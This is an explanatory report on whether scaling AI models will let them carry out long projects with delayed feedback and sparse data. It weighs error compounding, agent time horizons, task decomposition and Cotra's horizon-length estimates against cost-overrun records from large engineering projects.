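# Will scaling let AI handle long projects with delayed feedback and little data?

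## What makes a project long, slow to score and short of data

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means improving models by using more computing power and data. It has worked best on tasks that a computer can score immediately and a model can practise almost without limit, above all coding and mathematics. A large engineering project allows neither. Engineers who choose a reactor's cooling system learn years later whether they chose well, and they have few similar reactors to learn from.

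People who study AI progress disagree about whether further scaling will let models handle long projects with delayed feedback and little data. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) updated the measurements of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review saw the central question as how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

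### How models learn

A large language model starts with pretraining. Developers feed it an enormous body of text, have it predict each next word or word fragment, and adjust its internal numbers to reduce the error. Every word provides a correction, so feedback is immediate and abundant. What the model learns about bridges or reactors at this stage depends on what people have written about them.

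Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is called an episode. Often the only score is an outcome reward, which is given at the end of the episode and may be just pass or fail. It doesn't show which earlier choices produced the result, and working that out is called credit assignment. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or attempt.

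To do extended work, a model has to act as well as answer. An agent is a model that chooses an action, such as running a program or sending a message, and uses the result to choose the next one. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, uses "harness" to mean the software around the model that runs this loop, stores notes and handles errors.

Developers can scale by pretraining a larger model on more text, giving it more reinforcement learning, or spending more computation when it runs, either by letting it reason longer or by running many copies in parallel. Pretraining needs recorded text, and reinforcement learning needs attempts that can be scored. Extra computation at run time needs no new training data, but it helps most where the model can tell a good answer from a bad one.

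### Length, delay and scarcity

"Long" has at least three meanings. A task can take many steps, many hours of human work or a long stretch of calendar time, and a task that is long in one sense may be short in another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes while trying to get a file location from a colleague in a simulated company. Only two of those actions, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. It spent most of the other actions waiting for a reply. Repeated failures can also stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. In this report, a long-horizon task is therefore one whose result depends on many linked decisions, regardless of how much time it takes.

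The most widely used measure of length is hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates this by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. The doubling time is how long the time horizon of the best models takes to double.

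A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent runs unattended. The agent usually finishes much faster. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one each. METR wants tasks that are hard to split this way, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a fault that can be understood only by knowing the earlier repairs.

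The time-horizon measure becomes ambiguous at the scale of years. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) asked whether a three-year time horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with a manager's usual guidance, or that it could do the whole project alone. METR's tasks include no repeated exchanges with a human, so they can't be used to tell which interpretation is right.

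Feedback delay, a separate property, is the time between a decision and the evidence of whether it was right. A related idea from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. Separately, data is sparse when there are few recorded attempts with known outcomes from which to learn the task.

| Task | Length | Feedback delay | Recorded attempts |
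|---|---|---|---|
| Long computer-checked proof | Thousands of steps, perhaps months of human work | Minutes | As many as the developer will pay for |
| Bet on an election | One decision | Months | Many past races, each somewhat different |
| First start-up of a one-off machine | Minutes | Seconds | Almost none |
| Bridge or new type of reactor | Thousands of linked decisions over years | Years | Dozens, or none of the same design |

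The proof may be harder than anything a bridge engineer does, but proof-checking software can pass or reject each new attempt automatically. That makes it a checkable task, meaning one whose success a quick, easy test can establish. Choosing a research direction is a judgment task, because no quick test settles whether the choice was good. METR points out that anything a computer can grade automatically can also be used for reinforcement learning. Progress on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence about projects unless it comes with transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another.

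Definitions of a task in research on agents can leave out how long it takes before anyone can check the result. Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state and a checkable criterion for completion. A reactor project has such a criterion, but nobody can apply it until the plant is running.

### A seven-year project beside a coding task

Suppose an organisation sets out to build a new type of power plant in seven years. Its staff make 3,000 decisions that matter. A choice of pump in the first year constrains the pipework in the second, and the pipework slows inspection in the fifth. At the end the plant works within its budget or it does not. Forty finished projects resemble it closely enough to learn from. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

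A model learning to fix a fault in a program can be scored much faster, because a set of tests takes a minute to run. By running copies in parallel, the developer collects 5,000 scored attempts a day. That would come to almost 13 million attempts in the seven years that one power plant takes.

The difference matters most for credit assignment. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and the developer wants to know whether a particular choice helps. The natural test is to compare the success rate of *n* attempts that include the choice with that of *n* attempts that don't. The difference between the two rates has a standard error of √(0.5/*n*), so detecting an increase of five percentage points at two standard errors takes 800 attempts in each group. The coding developer gets those 1,600 attempts in under eight hours.

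If the forty power plants are split evenly on just one of the 3,000 decisions, the difference in success rates between the two groups has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Only a choice that changed the chance of success by about 32 points would stand out. Even that assumes the groups are otherwise alike, but real plants also differ in site, regulator, contractor and decade.

Errors also tend to surface late, even in short runs. Wang and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of the error in 95 failed agent runs. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was two-thirds of the run. In a seven-year project, those proportions would put the error in the second year and its discovery in the sixth.

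The comparison overstates the contrast in one respect, because engineers don't learn to build power plants from final outcomes alone. They also have physics, design codes and accident reports, and during a project they get component tests, design reviews and monthly accounts. These tests, reviews and accounts can serve as proxy signals, which are early measurements used in place of an outcome that has not yet arrived. How much of the final result such signals predict is an empirical question, and much of the dispute over scaling depends on the answer.

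### How many projects are on record, and how people fare

Bent Flyvbjerg, an emeritus professor at Oxford, and his collaborators have the largest collection of project outcomes. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) reports that it covers over 16,000 projects of 23 types, with more than 400,000 data points. That is about 25 data points per project, which can describe how a project turned out but hardly the thousands of decisions that led there. The researchers had comparable cost data for 11,011 projects. The average time from the final decision to invest until the result goes into use ranges from one to 14 years, depending on the type of project.

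| Project type | Projects compared | Average cost overrun | Share over budget by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Bridges | 61 | 26% | 21% |
| Tunnels | 69 | 36% | 28% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

No project type outside roads, mining and information technology has as many as 500 entries. The world has far more than 61 bridges, but reliable written records of both their expected and actual costs are scarce. For some kinds of project, no such records exist. Fusion power, for example, has no past plants to compare against, which *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) treats as the central difficulty in estimating costs.

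Extreme results make small samples even less reliable. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026) lists cost overruns for 22 Olympic Games from 1968 to 2022, ranging from 2% for Beijing in 2008 to 720% for Montreal in 1976. Leaving out Montreal lowers the average overrun from 161% to 135%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe such extremes with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of projects whose ratio of actual to estimated cost exceeds *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−α). They found an α of 2.63 for solar, wind, transmission lines and pipelines, which builders assemble from repeated modules. Doubling *x* then cuts the share of projects above it to about a sixth of what it was. For the other 19 project types combined, α was 0.97, so doubling *x* cuts the share only to about half. A Pareto distribution with an α below 1 has no finite average, so the sample average does not stabilise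 as more cases are added.

This is somewhat circular, since the modular group consists of the four project types with the smallest average overruns. Real budgets are also finite. But however the statistics are interpreted, it is hard to learn from thirty cases that include an occasional overrun like Montreal's.

Managers can exaggerate how unusual their projects are. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) examine this tendency in *Uniqueness Bias* and hypothesise that it leads to poor performance. Comparing a project with a wider range of others eases the shortage of data for some purposes. Flyvbjerg told CleanTechnica (2024) that the first 258 projects in the collection were enough to start estimating likely overruns in cost and time. But estimating a typical overrun is much easier statistically than finding out which decisions cause it, and a project manager needs to do both.

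The human standard for big projects is low. According to Next Big Idea Club's summary of Flyvbjerg's work, nearly 48% finish on budget, 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and 0.5% also deliver the promised benefits. The very largest projects do worse. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) found that nine in ten ran over budget, with no improvement over 70 years of data. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) found that 61% of solar projects were on or under budget, compared with 3% of nuclear power plants. A separate group at Boston University found that energy projects on average cost 40% more to build than expected and took almost two years longer than planned.

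These figures are an imperfect yardstick for AI. An overrun depends on the estimate as well as the work, so more cautious estimates could reduce overruns without any improvement in the work. Flyvbjerg's collection probably also makes the average organisation look better than it is, because organisations that keep good records and share them tend to be better run.

Information technology is the most relevant row in the table for anyone who expects coding skill to carry over to long projects. Developers can test small pieces of software in seconds, and the table has more recorded projects of this type than of any other. Yet *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* finds that cost risk is higher in IT projects than in the other 22 types, which suggests that testing the pieces quickly has not made whole projects predictable, at least when people run them.

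### Shrinking, constant or growing

Task length can be measured in hours of human work. The gap between checkable tasks and tasks with delayed feedback and sparse data is then the ratio between the longest task of each kind that a model completes half the time. The question is whether that ratio will shrink, stay constant or grow as developers scale models up.

A constant ratio would still be good news for anyone hoping to automate large projects. If the checkable tasks models can do were 1,000 times longer than the projects they can do, projects would trail by about ten doublings. METR gives six to seven months per doubling as the long-run trend for software and research tasks, so the lag would be five to six years. A shrinking ratio would shorten the lag. If the ratio grew, models could keep improving at projects while falling further behind their own performance on code, and forecasts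 of project ability based on coding progress would become less accurate each year.

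## The case that larger models will close the gap

People who expect scaling to let AI handle long projects argue that these projects need no special method because they consist of short steps. Models get better at short steps as developers scale them up, and a small improvement on each step greatly increases the length of work a model can finish.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has held a broad version of this view since 2017 and calls it the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that clever techniques matter little compared with a few inputs, chiefly computing power, plenty of varied data, long training and an objective that can keep rewarding improvement. For long projects, the variety of the data matters most. According to Amodei, the early language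 model GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could continue a list of house sizes and prices, performing a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same path as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, and says that skill already spreads from tasks a computer can verify to tasks it can't.

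Amodei gave 90% odds that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". The remaining doubt was partly about work that is hard to verify, with planning a mission to Mars as the first example. Such a mission is a long engineering project with delayed feedback and almost no precedents, so even a confident believer in scaling is least sure about the kind of task this report covers.

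### How accuracy turns into length

Suppose a task has *k* steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, the chance of success is *p*^*k*. Setting that equal to one half gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

*k* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Chance of completing 3,000 steps |
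|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | Less than one in a trillion |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 5% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 74% |

When errors are rare, the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would add only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. The power plant, with its 3,000 decisions, is almost certain to fail at the accuracy in the table's first row and likely to succeed at the accuracy in the last.

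An online post, *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, used this argument against the complaint that each further point of accuracy requires exponentially more computing power and data. The post at first overstated the result. A commenter pointed out that success on a task of fixed length is a polynomial in *p*, not an exponential, and that the longest feasible task grows faster than linearly as *p* rises. Task length grows exponentially over time only if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

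Scaling narrows the gap between checkable tasks and projects only if errors on project decisions fall faster than errors on the steps of checkable tasks. If both error rates fall by the same factor, compounding lengthens the tasks and the projects that a model can complete by the same factor, and the ratio between the two lengths stays constant.

### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data without having to define a step. He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing, called the hazard rate, during each minute that a task would take a person. The agent's chance of success would then fall with task length as a radioactive sample decays with time, and its 50% time horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would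 have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for higher reliability. The time horizon at success rate *q* is ln(*q*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% time horizon, or about a third of it for 80% success, a seventh for 90%, a seventieth for 99% and one seven-hundredth for 99.9%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 100 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about an hour and a half. When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with time horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which is reasonably close to the predicted 0.32.

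On the scaling view, this means that greater reliability will come with time. Halving the hazard rate doubles the time horizon at every success rate, so AI reaches 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about six doublings after it reaches 50%. Ord estimated that this would take about four years, based on the seven-month doubling time METR had then measured.

Ord later withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepting a reanalysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter for whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. A value of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a lower value means it falls. Models clustered around 0.6, and humans came out at about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout a task, but the parameter had hardly changed over the years.

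The choice of curve matters little near the 50% time horizon but a lot far from it. On a task ten times as long as the 50% time horizon, a constant hazard gives a 0.1% success rate, while a Weibull curve with a parameter of 0.6 gives about 6%. But the same Weibull curve makes high reliability harder to reach, with a 99% time horizon less than a thousandth of the 50% one. METR's own type of curve fits the data about equally well but gives a 99% time horizon 20 times longer than the Weibull does. Ord concluded that 99% time horizons are "deeply uncertain".

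The hazard may only appear to fall because success rates are averaged over different tasks. Suppose that half the tasks of every length suit the agent and half don't. Almost all its successes on long tasks will come from the suitable half, so the average success rate levels off as tasks get longer, even if the hazard never falls within any single task. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual time-horizon curves cannot rule out a hazard that rises as a task goes on.

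Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether a model's hazard, its chance of failing at each moment, changes as the task goes on. If the hazard is constant, a model is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises, success at the two-hour task is less likely. Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model with a clearly falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the five strongest models all showed signs of a rising hazard. In the newer release, those signs depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times, and they disappeared for tasks on which people had actually been timed. The test also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder per hour from the start, the data would look the same as if the hazard rose.

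### Testing execution alone

These curves describe whole tasks, which mix planning, knowledge and careful execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated execution, which means carrying out steps that someone else has chosen. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied the knowledge, and the sequence of words supplied the plan.

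The researchers first tested seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge and most of the models had started out equally accurate. The gains from size showed no sign of levelling off, though three or four sizes per family is weak evidence for a trend.

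Accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant *p*. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With an entirely correct record, open models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 dropped, even for the largest models. They call this effect self-conditioning. Pretraining may be the cause, since it teaches a model to produce likely continuations, and mistakes are likely to be followed by more mistakes. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found a similar effect in long written answers, where changing how much of the answer so far was correct changed the accuracy of what came next.

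So errors aren't independent, and greater size doesn't fix the problem for models that answer without reasoning first. Reasoning did fix it in this experiment. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering were about equally accurate at turn 100 however many earlier answers in the record were wrong, even if all of them were. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely text, and the models no longer had access to their earlier reasoning, so they may have approached each turn afresh.

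Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100. The researchers then measured the longest sum that several leading 2025 models could each complete at least 80% of the time. The last column below is calculated backwards from that length using *p*^*k*.

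| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

These models would get nearly the same score on a test of 100 single steps, yet the first can do a task 18 times as long as the last. This is the best direct evidence for the compounding argument, but it comes from an addition task, and Sinha and colleagues call improvement on that task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also read through failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning.

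### Dividing a project among agents

A developer can also shorten the steps each agent has to take. Large organisations already work this way, since no single engineer holds a whole power plant in mind and people pass drawings, specifications and minutes to one another. Agents can do the same with written notes. In Patel's 2025 interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken said that agents could already look up their own context and store facts for later.

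*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) divided a task as finely as possible, so that each agent made only one move. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent received the strategy, the current arrangement and the previous move, and returned its move and the new arrangement. Several agents attempted each move until one answer led the others by three votes. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, and completed the puzzle without an error.

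If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes agree with one another, then the right answer wins by a margin of *v* votes with probability

*p*^*v* / (*p*^*v* + (1 − *p*)^*v*)

With 99% accuracy per vote, a margin of three votes leaves about one wrong move in a million, and a margin of four leaves one in 100 million. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical. If each agent handles several moves at once, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent, because whole sequences seldom match.

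Voting helps less when agents make the same mistakes. One move in the puzzle took 18 rounds to settle. The researchers reduced such cases by discarding answers that were badly formatted or too long. Answers above roughly 700 tokens (words or word fragments) were wrong about one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter answers. Sinha and colleagues had also tried majority voting, on models whose input included their whole history, and it helped little.

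Some work can't be divided so cleanly, and an agent has to ketrack of its progress. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length fingerprint. The model had to make 196 tool calls in order and carry four large numbers from each call to the next. At 99% accuracy per call, 14% of runs would be expected to succeed. Through one provider, the model got the exact fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer. Another 71 runs produced none, either because the model looped or stopped early or because the researchers aborted them. The success rate fell sharply when Pai and Xian withheld the model's earlier reasoning. Doing so may have helped in the addition experiment, so what an agent's notes should contain evidently depends on the task.

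Useful notes are even harder to write for long projects. In the Towers of Hanoi, a note only has to record where the disks are, because nothing else about the earlier moves matters. In a power plant project, a note that records which pump the designers chose may omit why they rejected the alternatives, and an agent that reroutes the pipework two years later may need those reasons. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and started with a task already divided into steps, but a large part of designing a power plant is deciding how to divide the work.

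### What models already know about projects

Defenders of scaling also argue that a shortage of data matters less because a model doesn't begin a project as a novice. Its pretraining text includes accident investigations, audits, engineering textbooks, and histories and post-mortems of past projects. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said in Patel's 2025 interview that language models have a "wonderful prior" over the tasks people care about. Older game-playing systems earned almost no reward for a long time at the start of training, while they learned the basics. A language model can already do some of a new task, so it earns rewards from the beginning and needs fewer attempts.

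A model can also learn from documents in its prompt, without further training. In Patel's interview, Amodei acknowledged that models need far more text than people do to learn during training, but argued that they adapt very well within a context of a million tokens. A context that size could hold roughly 18,000 words on each of forty past projects similar to a new one. Few engineers have studied that many comparable projects so closely, but every copy of the model could.

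Reading accounts of past projects helps most with mistakes that people have noticed and explained. A model can learn from a post-mortem that a certain valve sticks or that a certain kind of contract tends to cause delays. But post-mortems rarely show what would have happened if the builders had chosen differently, and forty accounts still cover only forty outcomes. Training experiments can partly test whether what a model learns this way improves its decisions on new projects.

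### Recognising a wrong step

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because real projects survive many mistakes. Suppose a model errs on a share *e* of its steps but repairs a share *r* of those errors before they do lasting harm. The 50% length is then about 0.69/(*e*(1 − *r*)). A model that gets 99% of steps right and repairs 95% of its errors would have a 50% length of nearly 1,400 steps, compared with 69 if it repaired none. Repairing more errors can therefore increase the length of task a model can finish as much as making fewer errors does.

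The evidence on how well agents repair mistakes is mostly discouraging. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models which take a wrong turn in a conversation do not recover. Of the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These figures can't be used to estimate *r*, because the sample leaves out every run in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed. In 56 of the 95 runs the error lay in a plan or policy, so returning the agent to an earlier saved state would only have led it to repeat the mistake. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, had done the planning for their models.

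Longer work is also harder to check. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) had models judge the steps in records of agents' work. On the longest quarter of the records, their accuracy at locating the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points. The leading models generally lost less accuracy than small open ones, and one model's accuracy stayed fairly stable when it reasoned before judging, so scaling may help here too.

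In all of these tests, someone could establish which steps were right. On a power plant, that may take years, and until then an agent may see no sign of a mistake. Voting can't solve this, because it finds the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. If a model has only a 40% chance of preferring the better of two pumps, voting until one pump leads by three votes selects the better one 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time. The better pump can also depend on the pipe layout, in which case the choice of pump has no right answer on its own.

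Some of the people who build these systems have moved towards this objection. In 2024 Douglas said that agents mainly lacked extra "nines of reliability", meaning the step from 99% to 99.9% and beyond. A year later, in Patel's interview, he thought that diagnosis was probably wrong. He said agents could handle intellectually difficult problems that were well defined, and did well where someone could give them a good feedback loop, but struggled when a task was vague or required a lot of discovery. Bricken, in the same interview, still thought reliability was what agents lacked.

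## The case that learning gets more expensive as tasks get longer

Halving a model's error rate doubles the length of task it can finish, but the training needed to halve it costs money. Sceptics of scaling argue that this cost rises with the length of the task. Each attempt at a longer task uses more computation, and the model may get only a pass or a fail at the end.

### Effective horizon length

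Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI), roughly AI that would make the world economy grow ten times faster. The estimate depends heavily on effective horizon length, which is how much data a model must process, on average, before we can tell with a given confidence whether a small change has made it better or worse. Cotra measures this in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the experience a person would have in one second, however fast the model runs.

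Delay is only one cause of a long horizon. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes the full definition, which also covers rare or noisy scores, outcomes that depend on luck, and unusual situations that matter a great deal. Betting on an election takes one decision, but luck plays such a large part that it takes many elections to tell a good method from a bad one.

Cotra's formula is

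training computation = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

where *F* is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second and *H* is the effective horizon in subjective seconds. The last term is the number of samples, each one horizon long, that a model with *P* parameters needs. Cotra estimated the constants *K* and α from existing models.

As an example, Cotra considered a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does, which she took to mean a horizon of one hour. With 3 billion parameters, 10^11 operations per second, *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion samples. Each sample lasts 3,600 seconds, so training takes roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, or $200 million at the price Cotra assumed. If each sample lasted one second instead, training would cost less than $100,000.

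Training compute is proportional to *H*, so lengthening the horizon from one second to one year multiplies the compute by about 30 million, even with the same model and number of samples. Cotra considered every horizon from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

| Assumption | Median horizon | Median training computation |
|---|---|---|
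| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 10^31 operations |
| Medium horizon | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 operations |
| Long horizon | About 1 year | 10^38 operations |

The medians summarise wide probability distributions, so they follow the formula only roughly. Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, explained the method for general readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He estimated that training a model larger than a human brain on tasks lasting days, weeks or months would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's total wealth. Cotra expected computing to become cheaper and spending to rise, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that she underestimated how quickly the computation effectively available to developers would grow.

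Cotra took year-long horizons seriously because she thought a single model with such large effects would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person, and existing training methods fell far short of that. Professional StarCraft players practise for a few years, whereas the AI system AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play. Developers might therefore have to train a model specifically to be a good learner, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution did something similar to animals over generations that lasted months or years, and it might take about as long to tell which of two similar learners is better. The argument applies directly to projects with little data, such as building a new type of reactor, where people have to learn things that nobody has written down.

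### Testing the formula

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested whether data needs rise with the horizon. Their model labelled handwritten digits and received an immediate reward for each correct label. The researchers then had the training procedure also credit each reward to earlier labels, over a window whose effective length, *h*, they varied from 1 to 256 labels. A longer window made it harder to work out which label had earned a reward, without making the digits harder to read.

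In theory, the noise in each training update should have a variance of roughly

Σ + Π(*h* + 1/*h* − 2)

where neither Σ nor Π depends on *h*. The first term is noise from the task itself and the second comes from giving credit to the wrong labels. At *h* = 1 the second term vanishes, and for large *h* it grows in proportion to *h*. A developer can cancel extra noise by averaging over proportionally more samples, so the data needed should be a constant plus an amount proportional to *h*. The number of labels the model needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely, although the fit was worse for short windows and large models.

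These results support Cotra's formula only once the second term dominates, and Hilton and colleagues did not know whether that happens on realistic tasks. Each digit was also independent of the last, so the task did not require exploration, and the model's choices did not affect later digits.

In the experiment, a longer horizon mostly multiplied the training computation needed by a constant and left the exponent relating model size to computation about the same. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training agents that act over many turns, still builds on this finding. If the finding also held for engineering projects, a task with a horizon 1,000 times longer than another's would need about ten more doublings of training computation, and that gap would not grow as models became more capable.

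### Mixing a few long examples with many short ones

Cotra's formula assumes that every training sample lasts for the full horizon, but developers don't have to train that way. Karnofsky thought transformative AI was unlikely to come from blind trial and error on long tasks. Developers can train a model a million times on writing the next sentence of an unfinished essay, and the model can then write a whole essay by repeating that step, without any training on complete essays. Karnofsky noted that the technical reviewers of Cotra's report disputed its treatment of task length more than anything else, and that some of them expected the most important tasks to be learnable from short examples.

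Language models already learn from such a mixture, since they spend most of pretraining on single words and then attempt longer tasks during reinforcement learning. If a share *p* of the samples last *L* seconds and the rest last one second, the average horizon is about 1 + *pL* seconds. If 1% of the samples last a year, the average is almost four days, and training takes more than 300,000 times as much compute as it would with only one-second samples. Even if only about one sample in 30 million lasted a year, the compute would double.

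The more a model learns about long tasks from shorter ones, the fewer long samples it needs. Cotra illustrated this with ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds (32 years), each ten times the last. A share *q* of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on. With *q* = 0.2 the average horizon is 4.4 years, and with *q* = 0.8 it is 15 minutes. At *q* = 0.9, the same calculation gives nine seconds, because each tenfold increase in length comes with a tenfold drop in the number of samples. Raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.9 therefore lowers the estimated cost more than ten-million-fold. Cotra noticed that people's intuitions about transfer explained much of their disagreement about when transformative AI would arrive, and she remained very uncertain herself.

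One reason to expect long samples to be rare is that the long-range part of a skill may be simple. Cotra imagined a robot that earns a reward only if it walks left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk is complicated but gives quick feedback, and "keep going left" is easy to learn. OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2 reached a high level with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts around 20. Its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy. Tactical skill probably makes up for less in a power plant project, because even flawless drawings are of little use if they are for the wrong cooling system.

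The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so evolution may have needed to learn relatively little over horizons of many years. When Cotra assumed a model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes and horizons of one to 32 years, the median estimate fell to 3 × 10^33 operations. She doubted that developers could design such a compact model. She reasoned that if learning to learn required so little information, a model that mastered new games quickly should have cost about $2 million in 2020, but nobody had built one.

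The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that people handle a twenty-year project by dividing it into stages and learning new skills as they go. Going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks may therefore require more new abilities than going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks. If so, the resources needed for learning would rise steeply at first and then level off.

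*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by a researcher at the research group Epoch, concluded that the formula was hard to use for prediction. Nobody can reliably measure a real task's horizon, and using the length of the whole task overstates the training needed when a model can first learn from easier or shorter tasks. The researcher found weak theoretical support for the basic relationship and inconclusive experimental evidence. Karnofsky's objection can also support either side of the argument, because he warned that giving an AI a huge number of tries at an important task might itself be prohibitively difficult.

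An episode can also last years but take few subjective seconds of computation because, as Cotra pointed out, an agent may act only at the start and then wait for the consequences. For example, a model might choose a pump in a minute of computing and learn six years later whether the choice was good.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

When Cotra wrote, developers trained language models almost entirely by having them predict text. They have since moved towards reinforcement learning. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) restates the problem in terms of information, comparing how much a model can learn per token from each kind of training. Ord measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

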